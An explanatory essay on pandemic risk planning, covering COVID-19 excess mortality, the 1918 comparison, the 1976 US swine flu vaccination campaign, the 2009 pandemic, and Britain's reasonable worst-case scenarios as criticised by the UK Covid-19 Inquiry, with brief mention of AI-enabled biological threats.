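# What COVID-19 and earlier pandemic planning teach about worst-case biological risk in the age of AI

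## Worst-case outcomes and what COVID-19 did

A pandemic is an epidemic that crosses national borders and reaches people over much of the world. Influenza has caused several in the past 150 years, of enormously different sizes. Governments try to limit the damage through preparedness, which means building the capacity to detect, limit and survive an emergency before it happens, such as laboratories, stockpiles, vaccine factories and trained staff. This capacity costs money every year, but the disaster that would justify it may not happen for decades. How much to spend, and how early to act on unclear signs, depends on how much weight planners give to unlikely but very bad outcomes. COVID-19 is the largest recent test of those judgements, and people who worry about engineered diseases, or about what AI might add to them, often cite it as evidence.

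### The death toll

Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021. The true toll was probably close to three times that. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths over the two years at 14.8 million, with an uncertainty interval from 13.2 million to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal conditions.

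A death usually enters the reported count only if someone tested the patient or a doctor wrote COVID-19 on a certificate, and much of the world had too little testing and certification. Taylor reports in *Covid-19*, a news article in the medical journal BMJ, that 70 countries produce no cause-of-death certificates. The excess count needs only the total number of deaths, so it includes people killed by the virus but not recorded as COVID-19 deaths, and people who died of other things because hospitals could not treat them. It also subtracts the deaths that the pandemic prevented through lighter traffic and less seasonal influenza. In Australia, Japan and New Zealand, prevented deaths outnumbered the additional ones during the first two years. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimate that the infection killed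 about 11 to 12 million of the 14.8 million people counted as excess deaths.

The larger figure is still an estimate, and it is uncertain in places. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death counts for only 100 countries, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region. For most of the others, they used data such as test results, lockdown measures, temperature and national income to predict deaths. Estimates are uncertain even for countries with good records, because they depend on how many people would have died without the pandemic. A change in that baseline cut Germany's estimated excess deaths from 195,000 to 122,000.

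India matters most to the total. It reported 481,000 deaths, while WHO estimates 4.74 million, a figure Msemburi and colleagues projected from the records of 17 of its 36 states and territories. The Indian health ministry rejected the result and objected to the use of mathematical models, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The objection gives some reason to doubt the exact global estimate but little support for the reported count. Even without India, the rest of the world had about 10.1 million excess deaths, roughly twice the 4.9 million reported.

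The gap between excess and reported deaths has since widened. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths. By 2023 countries were testing so little that for each death reported, about nine more were not.

### The comparison with 1918

The usual benchmark for a very bad pandemic is the influenza of 1918 to 1920, and its death toll is even more uncertain. In *Updating the Accounts* (2002), Johnson and Mueller estimated about 50 million deaths and warned that the real number might be twice as high. A later study by Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated 17.4 million. The world population was then about 1.8 billion. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) puts the share of people who died at 0.95 percent for the lowest estimate, 2.7 percent for 50 million deaths and 5.4 percent for 100 million.

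COVID-19 killed about 0.19 percent of the world's people in its first two years, measured by excess deaths, and about 0.28 percent over four years. The 1918 pandemic killed a share between three and nineteen times as large, or roughly ten times as large if it killed an estimated 50 million people, about 2.7 percent of the population. A pandemic that killed the same 2.7 percent of 7.8 billion people would kill about 210 million.

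Madhav and colleagues write that the 1918 pandemic was "orders of magnitude" more severe than COVID-19, but they compare the highest estimate of deaths for 1918 with reported COVID-19 deaths, which they consider an undercount. Using excess deaths for COVID-19 reduces the difference to one order of magnitude or less. That is still large enough to show that COVID-19 was far from the worst case planners should consider.

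Part of the difference between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 death tolls comes from the conditions of the time rather than the virus. In 1918, influenza struck a poor, war-weakened world without antibiotics, and many of its victims, perhaps most, died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the infection. But it also killed large numbers of young adults, whereas COVID-19 mainly killed old people, and lockdowns and vaccines reduced the COVID-19 toll. There is also no reason to treat the 1918 toll as an upper limit. Madhav and colleagues point out that the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed about a hundred times as many people as earlier Ebola outbreaks had. A planner who had treated the previous record as the limit would have been badly wrong.

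### Tails, return periods and two ways to choose

The tail of a range of possible outcomes is its rare, most severe end. A tail is fat when events become rarer only slowly as they get larger, so that a few very large ones cause most of the total harm. Influenza pandemics seem to follow this pattern. Our World in Data lists death tolls for those of 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The highest estimates for the other four add up to about 13.5 million, which is less than the lowest estimate for 1918.

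Planners describe such risks with an exceedance probability, the chance that an event of a given severity or worse begins within a stated period, usually a year. The return period is one divided by the annual exceedance probability. An event with a 1 percent chance each year has a return period of 100 years, and people call it a 100-year event.

The name is misleading because it suggests a timetable, when such an event could happen in any year. If the chance is 1 percent each year, the chance of going 25 years without one is 0.99 to the 25th power, or about 78 percent. So there is a 22 percent chance of at least one in 25 years, about the length of a career in government. Over a century, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, and the chance of two or more is about one in four. These calculations assume that the years are independent and the risk stays constant, but Madhav and colleagues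 suspect that the risk is rising as people travel more and come into closer contact with wildlife.

A hypothetical example shows why rare catastrophes make decisions hard. Suppose a country can afford a programme against only one of two threats. The first is an endemic disease, one that is always present, which kills 10,000 people every year. The second is a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year and would kill a million people. Either programme would eliminate its threat.

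| The country pays for | Deaths in an ordinary year (99 percent chance) | Deaths in a catastrophe year (1 percent chance) | Average deaths a year | Deaths in the worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme against the endemic disease | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The programme against the catastrophe | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The average column shows the expected value, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the first row, that is 0.99 times zero plus 0.01 times a million, or 10,000. Neither programme is better when judged by expected deaths. But a planner would fund the programme against the catastrophe under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.

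Maximin ignores how likely the catastrophe is. If the annual chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be a single death a year, yet maximin would still recommend leaving the endemic disease alone. Expected value avoids that absurdity but requires a probability, which nobody knows well for rare events. If the true chance is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, the catastrophe programme is worth twice as much. The historical record may not reveal the mistake. Even with a 1 percent annual chance, there is a 78 percent probability that the past 25 years contain no catastrophe, in which case an official who averaged deaths over that period would put its expected toll at zero.

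Estimates for real diseases produce a near-tie like the one in the table. Using simulated pandemics, Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, close to the annual toll of about 2.4 million from ordinary infections of the lower airways. They argue that planners should give pandemics at least equal attention, because a sudden spike in deaths may disrupt an economy more than the same number spread evenly. This is a reason to look beyond the average without discarding the probabilities.

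Rare events also distort how people judge decisions afterwards. The country that pays for the catastrophe programme will most likely go 25 years without needing it, and critics will then call the money wasted. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have produced in experiments, is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-makers could have known at the time.

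### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Outbreaks can be natural, accidental or deliberate. In a natural outbreak, a pathogen (an organism or virus that causes disease) reaches people without any laboratory or weapon involved, usually from an animal. Nearly all modern pandemics appear to have started this way. An accidental outbreak starts when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or another facility, or infects someone during research. The 2021 Just Security essay *A Pandemic Isn’t the Only Kind of “Catastrophic Risk”* lists several, including smallpox in 1978 and the foot-and-mouth disease that reached British livestock in 2007. A deliberate outbreak is an attack. The categories can overlap. The 1979 anthrax leak, which may have killed as many as 105 people, was an accident at a site in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

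An engineered pathogen, one that people have deliberately altered or constructed, could cause an outbreak by accident or on purpose. An AI-enabled biological threat is any biological danger that AI makes easier to cause, more likely or more severe. The usual measure of AI's contribution is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources available.

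Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, but their simulations leave out accidents and attacks. Including them would have required modeling safety practices inside particular laboratories and the capabilities and strategies of terrorists. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to what an attacker will do next, because an attacker, unlike a virus in a bat, might change plans when a government builds a stockpile.

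Scientists and governments still dispute which category COVID-19, the disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2, belongs to. In its latest report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), WHO's advisory group on the question found that most of the published evidence supports a natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, though it could not establish when, where or how this happened. It could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the health records of laboratory staff or the safety documents that WHO had asked for. The group also considered whether scientists had manipulated the virus before it escaped, and found no evidence to favour this over changes that also occur in nature.

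In Nature, 23 of the group's 27 original members summarised their findings and restated the case for an animal origin (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, *COVID's origins*, 2026). The United States government instead presents a laboratory leak as the true origin in the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025). The argument intensified again in July 2026, after the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious-disease institute (Carlson, *Animal spillover?*, 2026). If the laboratory explanation is right, COVID-19, the deadliest respiratory pandemic since 1918, belongs to a category that the simulations of Madhav and colleagues leave out.

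## The 1976 swine flu campaign and the pandemic that did not come

In 1976 the United States government tried to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza pandemic that never arrived. The campaign reached more than 40 million people before officials stopped it because of a rare side effect. Critics at the time called it a fiasco, and people still use that word for it. People who took part still disagree about whether the government judged badly or was only unlucky.

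### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training post in New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. Most had that winter's ordinary influenza. But one recruit, who refused to go to hospital and went on an overnight hike instead, died on 4 February, and he and four others turned out to have a type of virus normally found in pigs. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 patients in all, including the recruit who died. It estimates from blood tests that the virus infected about 230 recruits; the estimate in 1976 was as high as 500. None of the patients investigators interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing between people. Yet nobody isolated it outside the fort, and it had vanished there by the end of February.

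Experts were worried because the virus was related to the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many also believed that influenza pandemics occurred about every ten or eleven years and that the next was due by the end of the decade. That theory rested on very few cases. Walter Dowdle, who ran the virus laboratory at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976, later counted gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years between the recognised pandemics and found no pattern (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, 2006).

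### How a possibility became a national campaign

The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. Joseph Califano, health secretary in the next administration, commissioned it, and Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed most of the people involved.

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met to review the evidence. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number aloud. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

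David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum for his superiors. In it he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza and called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers did face a real deadline, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Sencer proposed that the government buy vaccine for everyone and help the states to inject it, at a cost of $134 million.

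When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked what the probability was, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero, and he thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had declined to act because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. This reasoning is close to maximin, and the next election was a further reason to follow it. The same day, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans.

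Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the chance of the virus spreading and the chance of it being as deadly as in 1918 were separate questions. If each was 2 percent, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500. Sencer and Donald Millar, who managed the programme, say in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff raised the fear of a repeat. Their account has some support, since the figure of a million deaths came from Mathews, but Sencer's memorandum listed the American deaths of 1918 among its opening facts.

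On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. Alexander was not there. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone raised a hand. He then asked for objections and heard none, though one expert later regretted staying silent. That afternoon Ford asked Congress for $135 million, enough to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

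### Forty million injections

The campaign started late. Children turned out to need two doses, and the manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government took over their legal liability. Injections began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were a coincidence. Some people of that age die every day, so the CDC had expected deaths soon after vaccination, but it had not warned the public.

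By 16 December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, about twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Sencer and Millar give 45 million. By then doctors had found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that spreads up the body and is occasionally fatal. More reports followed. By January 1977 the CDC's data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk of the syndrome by eleven, to about one in 105,000, and that the risk of death was about one in two million. For 40 million people, those rates imply about 20 deaths and roughly 380 cases, about 350 of which would not have happened without vaccination. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, gives one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases using Sencer and Millar's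 larger count of people vaccinated.

The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. Califano released some of the vaccine for high-risk people in February, when a different influenza strain broke out in Miami. He also replaced Sencer. As Sencer and Millar argue, nobody would have stopped the programme for a risk this small if swine flu had been spreading. Because it wasn't, vaccination had no benefit to outweigh the risk.

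### What Neustadt and Fineberg thought went wrong

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that Ford wanted to protect the public and that some response was inevitable. They criticize how officials made the decision, starting with the lack of a probability estimate. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give one because they thought it unscientific to quantify a judgement. But if a forecast says only "strong possibility", nobody can tell when the possibility has become weaker. Two advisers could also agree on mass vaccination without discovering that they disagreed about the risk, one expecting a mild pandemic and the other fearing a severe but unlikely one.

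One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, described the logic of the March meeting as a table with four boxes. Public health was safe in every box except the one with a pandemic and no programme. By this reasoning, the probability of a pandemic is irrelevant, because having a programme is never worse than not having one. That is true only if the vaccine harms nobody, and the Guillain-Barré cases fell in the box with a programme and no pandemic.

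The study's other main criticism is that Sencer tied making the vaccine to using it. Because of the eggs, the decision on manufacturing had to be made quickly, but the decision on injections, which would begin in the summer at the earliest, did not have to be made in March. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was a kind of insurance, which officials had failed to separate from the decision to immunise everyone. Vaccine was also most of the cost, at $100 million of Sencer's $134 million.

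If officials had separated the two, they would have had to answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a trigger, an observable sign agreed in advance that sets off a specified action. In 1976, the trigger might have been a second outbreak of a given size. AI companies now also look for triggers to decide when to tighten their biological safeguards.

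Sencer's staff had considered waiting but rejected it because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, infected people fell ill within days, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics could start vaccinating. Kilbourne, the most prominent of the virologists who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

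In April 1976 WHO looked at nearly the same evidence and recommended that countries making the vaccine store it in bulk and watch for further cases, which was close to what Alexander wanted. In *WHO Knows Best* (2010), the historian George Dehner says he thinks the experts played down the danger, perhaps unconsciously, because hardly any country besides the United States could make enough vaccine for its population. Dehner also argues that waiting would have failed if the pandemic had come. In 1957 and 1968 the new influenza peaked less than six months after it was discovered, and no country vaccinated in time. But those countries had to begin without a vaccine, whereas Alexander wanted one ready in storage. Some of the sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could then have organised and vaccinated within two months.

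### Wrong or only unlucky?

An expected-value calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how much depends on that dispute. Suppose a pandemic is of the milder kind seen in 1957 and 1968, and that vaccinating 100 million Americans before it arrives would save 20,000 lives. At the death rate estimated in 1977, side effects would kill 50 people. The alternative is to make the vaccine but inject it only if the virus reappears. That saves fewer people in a pandemic, because some catch the virus before they are vaccinated, but nobody dies of side effects if the pandemic never comes. The table shows expected lives saved, minus deaths from side effects.

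| Assumed chance of a pandemic | Vaccinate at once | Make vaccine and wait, if delay loses half the benefit | Make vaccine and wait, if delay loses a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | −30 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 percent | 350 | 199 | 359 |
| 10 percent | 1,950 | 995 | 1,795 |
| 20 percent | 3,950 | 1,990 | 3,590 |

With a 10 or 20 percent chance of a pandemic, vaccinating at once saves the most lives whichever view of delay is right. At 2 percent, the bottom of the advisers' private range, the best choice depends on the delay. At one in a thousand, vaccinating at once kills more people than it saves. The March decision was therefore defensible given what the advisers believed, and calling it a blunder because no pandemic came would be outcome bias.

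The chance of a pandemic fell after March. Dowdle writes that by early April the Fort Dix outbreak was "beginning to look like an isolated event". That month Alexander urged Sencer to hold off unless swine flu reappeared by September, either at home or in the Southern Hemisphere, where winter was coming. It did not reappear. A pandemic was still possible, because in 1918 the spring outbreaks had also come months before the great autumn wave, but everyone should have lowered their estimate of the risk. Officials had never stated an estimate, so they had none to revise. Buying the vaccine in March looks like a reasonable precaution, even though it proved unnecessary, but starting injections in October on the same argument is much harder to defend.

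Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) compared the programme's cost with the expected loss from an epidemic at the time. They polled experts anonymously that spring and used a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, which they thought could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. The expected loss was therefore about $600 million, while the programme would cost roughly a dollar for each person it aimed to reach. Even so, they found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best use of the money. A programme for adults of 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59 percent of them accepted. Their paper appeared on 30 September, the day before the injections began. A Gallup poll a month earlier had found that 53 percent of Americans intended to get the shot, but far fewer got it.

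### The 2009 pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

In 2009 another new influenza virus, also called swine flu, did spread around the world. It was mild for most people who caught it. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* cites a WHO figure of about 18,500 deaths, compared with a million or more in each of the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. The WHO figure is far too low because it counts only laboratory-confirmed deaths, but the pandemic was still much less deadly than governments had feared.

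Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. Inside Story reports a different charge from two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau. They said that WHO had removed severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met the new definition but not the old one. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* reports that American planners were by then also defining a pandemic by its spread and not its lethality. This is defensible because spread is visible early and severity often is not. But people who hear "pandemic" may think of 1918 and make the same mistake that Mathews made in his note to the budget director.

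WHO's director-general proposed an outside review in January 2010, and Fineberg, by then president of the American Institute of Medicine, chaired it. According to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011), the committee's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, with 15 recommendations, went to WHO's member states in May 2011. The finding on malfeasance does not settle whether WHO's alarm was proportionate. As in 1976, that depends on what officials could reasonably have believed before they knew how severe the disease was.

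### The price of false alarms

Defenders of both responses say that false alarms are to be expected when preparing for rare disasters. If officials act whenever the chance of a pandemic reaches 10 percent, they will act needlessly nine times out of ten, even if their estimates are perfect. They also cannot always wait for certainty. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (2009), which epidemiologists published in the first weeks of that year's outbreak, describes early action as accepting a small, nearly certain harm to reduce an uncertain chance of a much greater one. Sencer and Millar go further, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

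This argument is right as a reply to people who judge only by results, but it does not show that any particular alarm was worth raising. Sencer and Millar's version would justify acting on almost any threat, however unlikely. It also leaves out the harm that worried Neustadt and Fineberg most, the loss of trust. They feared that the next time the CDC gave a correct warning, it would seem like another false alarm.

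Even a modest loss of trust could change the result in the table. Suppose a needless campaign puts enough people off vaccines to cause 2,000 extra deaths in the next real pandemic, while leaving unused vaccine in storage does no such damage. With a 10 percent chance of a pandemic now, there is a 90 percent chance that the campaign proves needless, which reduces the expected benefit of vaccinating at once by 1,800 lives. That leaves an expected 150 lives saved, far fewer than waiting would save on either assumption about delay.

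The evidence that false alarms do this kind of damage is mixed. After 1976 some members of Congress scoffed at a new influenza programme as coming "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". But Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, and perhaps favourable, because millions of people had heard of influenza shots for the first time. Planning also seems to have improved. Before 1976 American officials had mostly waited for a new virus to appear before making plans, but from 1978 they made them in advance.

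It is harder to say whether the mild outcome of 2009 weakened later readiness. Countries that were badly prepared in 2020 may have relaxed after 2009, or they may never have been ready for a severe pandemic, and we can't tell which from their performance in 2020. The 1976 false alarm left governments better prepared for 2009 in one narrow respect, because it led health authorities to watch closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome during the 2009 vaccinations. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, found that the risk roughly doubled in the six weeks after a shot, compared with the elevenfold increase suggested by the 1976 data.

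## Britain's influenza plan and the reasonable worst-case scenario

After the mild pandemic of 2009, the British government asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review the country's response. She called it "proportionate and effective", but thought a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. In November 2011 the Department of Health published a new influenza strategy. It was still Britain's only national pandemic strategy when COVID-19 arrived, and ministers abandoned it almost at once.

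Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents. Her phrase is a little misleading because British planners had imagined far more deaths than COVID-19 caused, though they had thought much less about how to prevent them.

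### How officials chose a scenario

From 2005 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified assessment of the emergencies Britain might face at home over the next five years. It also produced a 20-year assessment of wider security threats, and in 2019 it merged the two. The public could read a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The health department designed the scenarios for human disease.

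Officials grouped similar risks together and chose one reasonable worst-case scenario to represent each group, instead of trying to list everything that might happen. Each scenario was meant to be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk to plan for, not a forecast. Officials then estimated each scenario's likelihood and impact.

In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. The 2019 threshold was similar. A scenario also had to represent the consequences of its whole group, and officials assumed that pandemic influenza could do this for every kind of pandemic.

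When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 percent in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. They put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent covered any influenza pandemic, including one as mild as that of 1968, so the annual chance of one that killed at least 750,000 people must have been lower. That lower figure would have been more useful to a minister deciding how much to spend. American officials had also failed to distinguish clearly between the chance of a pandemic and the chance of a severe one in 1976.

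The health department turned the scenario into planning assumptions. Half the population would have symptoms. Of those people, between 1 and 4 percent would need hospital care, and 2.5 percent would die if no treatment worked. For Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that means 33.5 million ill and up to 837,500 dead. The 2011 strategy set the aim of coping with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

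### Two scenarios of very different sizes

The assessments' only other scenario for human infectious disease was an emerging infection other than influenza. Hallett gives the figures for both scenarios. "Casualties" are people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging infection: deaths | Emerging infection: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
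| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza scenario barely changed between 2016 and 2019. Deaths were 2.5 percent of casualties in both years, so the rise to 820,000 reflects a larger population rather than a new view of the virus. In 2019 the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for an emerging infection.

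Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). That is about a thousand times the 2019 figure for an emerging infection and about a quarter of the figure for influenza.

The emerging infection scenario was so small because officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in Britain. The health department used the SARS figures even though the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had told officials in 2013 that another such outbreak was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely.

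The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the government's response. In the 2019 assessment, officials assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and warning the people an infected person has met) would bring an emerging infection under control. For influenza, they left out the effect of any countermeasures because nobody could predict how well these would work. They were therefore comparing a contained outbreak with an unchecked pandemic, and they had no scenario for a new virus that spread despite contact tracing.

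Successive assessments also stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received only two public health agencies' interim plans. Hallett doubts that a national plan ever existed.

### The Inquiry's five criticisms

Hallett's first criticism is that officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, which implied to the rest of government that they need not prepare separately for a pandemic caused by anything but influenza. Hine had warned in 2010 that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Hallett wants planners to consider a range of diseases instead, killing from 0.01 percent to 10 percent or more of those infected. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, answered that it "did not realistically have the capacity" for many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair objection to dozens of scenarios,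 but a second one at pandemic scale would have revealed the lack of preparation for pandemics other than influenza.

Planners also concentrated on the impact of a pandemic and neglected prevention. In the 2011 strategy, the health department assumed that Britain would almost certainly be unable to contain a new influenza virus, and planned to treat the sick and manage the dead. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged the prime minister in 2013 to use the risk assessment more for prevention. He repeated the advice to officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had begun "to sound like a broken record". Hancock thought this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, though he had been in charge of it for 18 months before the pandemic. But his argument is a good one, because officials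 would have followed the same plan in an influenza pandemic in 2020 and accepted mass death then too.

A third failing was that officials mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, though a pandemic can damage the economy and a weak economy can then damage health care. A government board observed in 2022 that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of responses such as lockdown. These measures had contributed to a 25 percent fall in GDP between February and April 2020. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy that the government had closed. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no western finance ministry had such a plan.

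Hallett also found that planners had ignored slow changes that leave people vulnerable. Official guidance classed children, pregnant women and people with mobility or mental health problems as vulnerable, but included little about poverty or health differences between ethnic groups. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the Inquiry's experts on health inequality, read the papers from 12 exercises and found no mention of what vulnerable people would need.

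Finally, officials did not connect the assessment to the country's capacity to respond. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracing and testing, described a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection as "large scale". The National Health Service had eight beds in specialist centres for airborne infections of this kind. If officials had compared these numbers with the cases expected in a serious outbreak, they would have seen how soon the system would fail. Hallett wants officials to ask what capacity a risk requires, and then how far existing capacity reduces that risk.

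### What the exercises had found

Britain rehearsed for epidemics repeatedly between 2003 and 2018. An exercise in June 2003, just after the country's SARS case, raised the issues of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Later exercises raised most of these again.

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus related to SARS that kills a large share of the people it infects. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including work on a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

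The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that it had partly carried out some of them, but nobody finished the South Korean paper or the planning for quarantine. South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand quickly, and used it in January 2020.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of the 22 detailed lessons was that social care would need a great deal of support if hospitals moved patients into care homes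 to free beds.

Theresa May, then prime minister, and other ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and agreed that officials should plan for several kinds of pandemic, look at more radical ways to control transmission, and consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home. None of this was included in the work plan of the board that the government set up to follow up Exercise Cygnus. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from the exercise was still incomplete.

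Several witnesses blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff from pandemic work. Yellowhammer made the delay worse, but the board had already missed its first deadline, in early 2018. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had also left the government "match fit", with about 15,000 extra staff it could move to pandemic work. The planning also gave the government larger stocks of critical medicines and better knowledge of supply chains.

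Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody practised stopping it, although critics often cite the exercise as the ignored warning of COVID-19. Carrying out its recommendations would probably have helped hospitals and care homes more than it helped testing. The Covid Inquiry later found that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care, as Ford (2026) reports in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*. Exercise Alice, which involved a coronavirus, was closer to what happened, but it ended at 50 cases. Nobody combined the two exercises to ask what Britain would do about a coronavirus on the scale of Cygnus.

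### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Hancock and lawyers for several departments told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was so unlikely that it counted as a black swan. The writer Nassim Taleb gave this name to catastrophes outside all experience, which nobody could reasonably have expected. Hallett writes that "It was not a black swan event", because after SARS and MERS another coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale was foreseeable.

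Much of Hallett's evidence dates from before 2020, which lessens the worry about hindsight bias in a report written four years after the event. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, warned in 2003 against assuming that SARS would not return or that the next outbreak would be controllable. WHO put SARS and MERS on its list of urgent research priorities in 2017. The following year it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

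However, neither SARS nor MERS had become a pandemic, and the advisory committee had declined to say how bad a new outbreak might be. A planner in 2019 could reasonably have thought a coronavirus pandemic improbable, but it still belonged in the assessment under the government's own rules. Two new coronaviruses had caused international outbreaks in about 17 years. If only one such virus in a thousand became a pandemic, the chance of a coronavirus pandemic would be roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, about ten times the threshold for inclusion.

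Lockdown is a harder case. Hallett criticises the government for failing to think about it in advance, yet in her introduction she calls the stay-at-home order of March 2020 "hitherto unimaginable". Ministers came close to the idea in February 2017, when they talked about keeping non-essential workers at home. But closing most of the economy by law goes much further, and few people anywhere seem to have planned for that.

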